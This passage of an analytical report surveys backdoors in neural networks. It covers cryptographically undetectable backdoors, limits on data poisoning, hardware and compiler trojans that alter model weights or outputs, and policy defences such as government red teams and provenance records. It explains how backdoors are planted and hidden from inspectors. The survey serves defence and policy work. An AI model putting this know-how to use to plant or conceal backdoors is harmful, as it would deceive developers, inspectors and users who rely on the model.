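Adding k shifts the angle of every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1 turns, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 3.5 turns makes it 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too.

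The altered lists are not quite random. If each list is plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per number, the points lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to k, so the distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes". Anyone who knows k can see the layers immediately. Without k, telling these lists from truly random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. If these problems really are hard, no efficient method can tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

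#### Why no chip result is of this kind

The theorem depends on honest training starting from random numbers, so many different sets of weights are legitimate, and the attacker only has to produce one that looks like the result of honest training. A chip's layout file, by contrast, specifies every cell, so a foundry that changes anything creates a difference that some measurement could in principle reveal.

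The chip experiments show only the limits of particular measurements. A2, for example, escapes electrical tests but would probably show up in a photograph. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers every efficient detection method, including those nobody has invented yet. Process variation makes each chip slightly random, but none of the chip studies proves that finding a trojan within that variation is as hard as breaking a cipher.

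#### How far the theorem reaches

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Michael Collins (not Dean Collins of DARPA), Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor with two free numerical libraries for Python, which shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean networks, but this adds little to the evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because a few tests can't establish what every possible test would find.

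Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one version from the other to get the backdoor's key, then use it on any other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently do even better than the attacker, because the network is so easy to fool. So the theorem shows that a backdoor can be impossible to detect, but this one gives its owner little extra power.

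More recent work covers networks closer to those people use. Bogdanov and colleagues study networks with many layers, the first of which is random and stays fixed. Their backdoored networks are so statistically close to ones without a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The backdoor lets someone with the key find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can do this efficiently.

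Choudhary and colleagues plant a backdoor in trained image classifiers and hide it by adding random noise to the weights. On one standard set of photographs, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with the same noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training wouldn't produce such a clean model. The objection is serious because a buyer could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and because the altered models lost up to about eight percentage points of accuracy. Eggen and colleagues' own method avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that nobody can detect the backdoor.

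None of these theorems covers a large language model trained in the usual way. Kalavasis and colleagues have a construction that includes language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows a limit on what an outsider can achieve by poisoning data. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on training examples, where each label shows whether the input should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule for its trigger by training on those examples, anyone else with as many examples can learn it by the same training. Such an attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender with that many examples to learn.

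Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the four attacked models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacked models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than guessing on new ones.

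The defender in this experiment has thousands of labelled examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting a model without a particular suspicion would lack. Kaneko's theorem is therefore more useful for investigating a known attack than for finding an unknown one. The theorem also doesn't protect against a dishonest trainer, who can write the weights directly or choose the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does.

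### Clean weights on a compromised machine

A weight file does nothing until a compiler translates it into instructions and a chip carries them out. Someone who inspects only the weight file is like a chip buyer who checks the layout file but not the chip itself.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues put a model backdoor inside an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. Chip makers usually don't know which models their customers will run, so the researchers designed a trojan that an attacker can program later. The attacker obtains a copy of the customer's model, works out a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible, and loads those changes into the chip. Whenever the chip runs that model, it replaces the original weights with the changed ones.

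In a test on a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on an FPGA, a hardware trojan replaced 30 weights of a traffic-sign network. The network then read stop signs as right-of-way signs in 78.15% of cases when the trigger was present. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and didn't slow it down. The model's file never changes, so its hash still matches and a scanner finds nothing in it.

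The attacker needs access twice, once while the chip is being designed or made and again after it is in use, so this attack is much harder than publishing poisoned text. Warnecke and colleagues consider it realistic for a state. They argue that inspecting the chip is infeasible in practice, partly because the effort doesn't fall with more samples. That is fair if the trojan came from the designer or in a purchased block, but too pessimistic if a foundry added it and the design house has a clean layout file, since the Bochum team found every added cell on its four chips.

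*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the model so that up to three neurons become unusually active when the trigger appears, but the model itself still gives the right answer. A small circuit in the accelerator changes the answer when it detects that activity. The trigger worked every time on three standard image datasets, and the circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

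The trigger doesn't change this model's answer on hardware without the trojan, so trigger inversion can't find the trigger there, and a scanner that examines only the model can miss the attack completely. Amgain and colleagues also call the circuit undetectable, but their evidence for that is weaker because they ran no hardware tests. Their study covers specialised chips for small devices, not the general-purpose graphics processors that run most large models.

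Compilers can also insert backdoors. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it translates, while their source code looks clean. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* explains how a compiler could do the same to a neural network. The compiler first identifies the kind of model it is translating, such as one for images or text, and then adds a suitable trigger. The post concludes that users need to know the origin of everything involved, and the order in which the training program received the data.

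A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still activate a backdoor. Compilers rearrange calculations to make them faster, which slightly changes how numbers round. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows, on six models and three compilers, that an attacker can prepare a model in which these differences decide whether the backdoor is active. The model behaves normally before compilation, and afterwards the trigger works every time. An inspector who tested only the original file would therefore miss the backdoor.

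Dean Collins's suggestion for chip design tools also applies here. A customer can compile the same model with tools from different suppliers and compare the results. This is more promising against a malicious compiler than against a prepared model, because two honest compilers also round numbers differently. In either case, a customer who only compares answers to ordinary inputs will miss a rare trigger.

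### Which chip defences carry over

Vetting people and sites is most useful for the later stages of training. Fine-tuning examples come mostly from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that an attacker would usually need inside access to poison them. They recommend programmes to detect insiders, tamper-proof logs, and approval by several people before a model is deployed. They also want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards with three levels based on the attacker's resources. The lowest level would protect against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that assigns 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. Levels defined by the attacker's budget would give red teams something clearer to test than the Trusted Foundry programme's accreditation, which was based on suppliers' sites, staff and procedures.

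Vetting employees is an incomplete defense for both chips and models, because someone who passes can still be dishonest. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security rules. For models, vetting also can't cover the millions of people whose public writing ends up in the pretraining data.

Split manufacturing has a looser counterpart in AI. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that separate teams should work on different stages of the data filters, so that no insider knows all the checks that poisoned text must pass. They concede that this slows the work, may make the filters worse, and gives a lot of power to the few people who know the whole system. Splitting a chip between factories stops an attacker from finding the right wires, but someone who poisons training data doesn't need to find the right weights, because training adjusts them automatically.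 Splitting the work on the filters therefore hides only the checks. An outsider who knows nothing about the filters can also publish many variants and hope that 250 documents get through.

Provenance records transfer better. Military buyers struggle to trace chips from unofficial resellers, while a developer can record the web address and date of every page it collects. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also recording which model wrote each synthetic example (text that one model produces to train another). A model can pass a hidden trait to another through seemingly unrelated text if both come from the same original model, so a poisoned model could affect its successors. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest keeping the data on storage that nobody can overwrite and logging every change. These records don't show whether a document is poisoned. But once someone has found a backdoor, they help the developer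 trace where it came from, remove the source and retrain the model, a fix that isn't possible for a finished chip.

Both think tanks propose government red teams, the idea taken most directly from DARPA's TRUST and IARPA's TrojAI. In Banerjee and Aarne's plan, intelligence agency teams would try to break into a developer's systems, while private security firms would start with access and try to poison a model. They would attack copies of the training system, because spoiling a real training run could cost millions of dollars. Early exercises would give the attackers full access and knowledge of the defences, and later ones would gradually take these away to show how much protection is enough. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend regularly planting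 known poisoned samples to check that the filters still catch them.

IFP proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, run jointly by the departments of Commerce and Defense. Red teams would try to plant sleeper agents through the data and the later stages of training, and blue teams would look for gaps in the tools for preventing them. IFP thinks TrojAI addressed the right problem but was too small and too far from the companies that build the most advanced models. The second criticism is well founded, because TrojAI's own test team trained the models that the contractors searched.

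Both plans cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. The weaknesses it exposed led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. This is good evidence that such exercises can get a government to act, but weaker evidence that they would work for poisoned models. A network intruder knows fairly quickly whether an attack has succeeded, whereas text planted before pretraining may take months to show any effect. Banerjee and Aarne say they aren't sure how to run such an exercise for poisoned models.

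They also want the results classified, with anonymised lessons for the companies that take part. This would keep useful information from attackers, but it would also leave outside researchers and most buyers unable to judge how well the defences work, as happened with TRUST.
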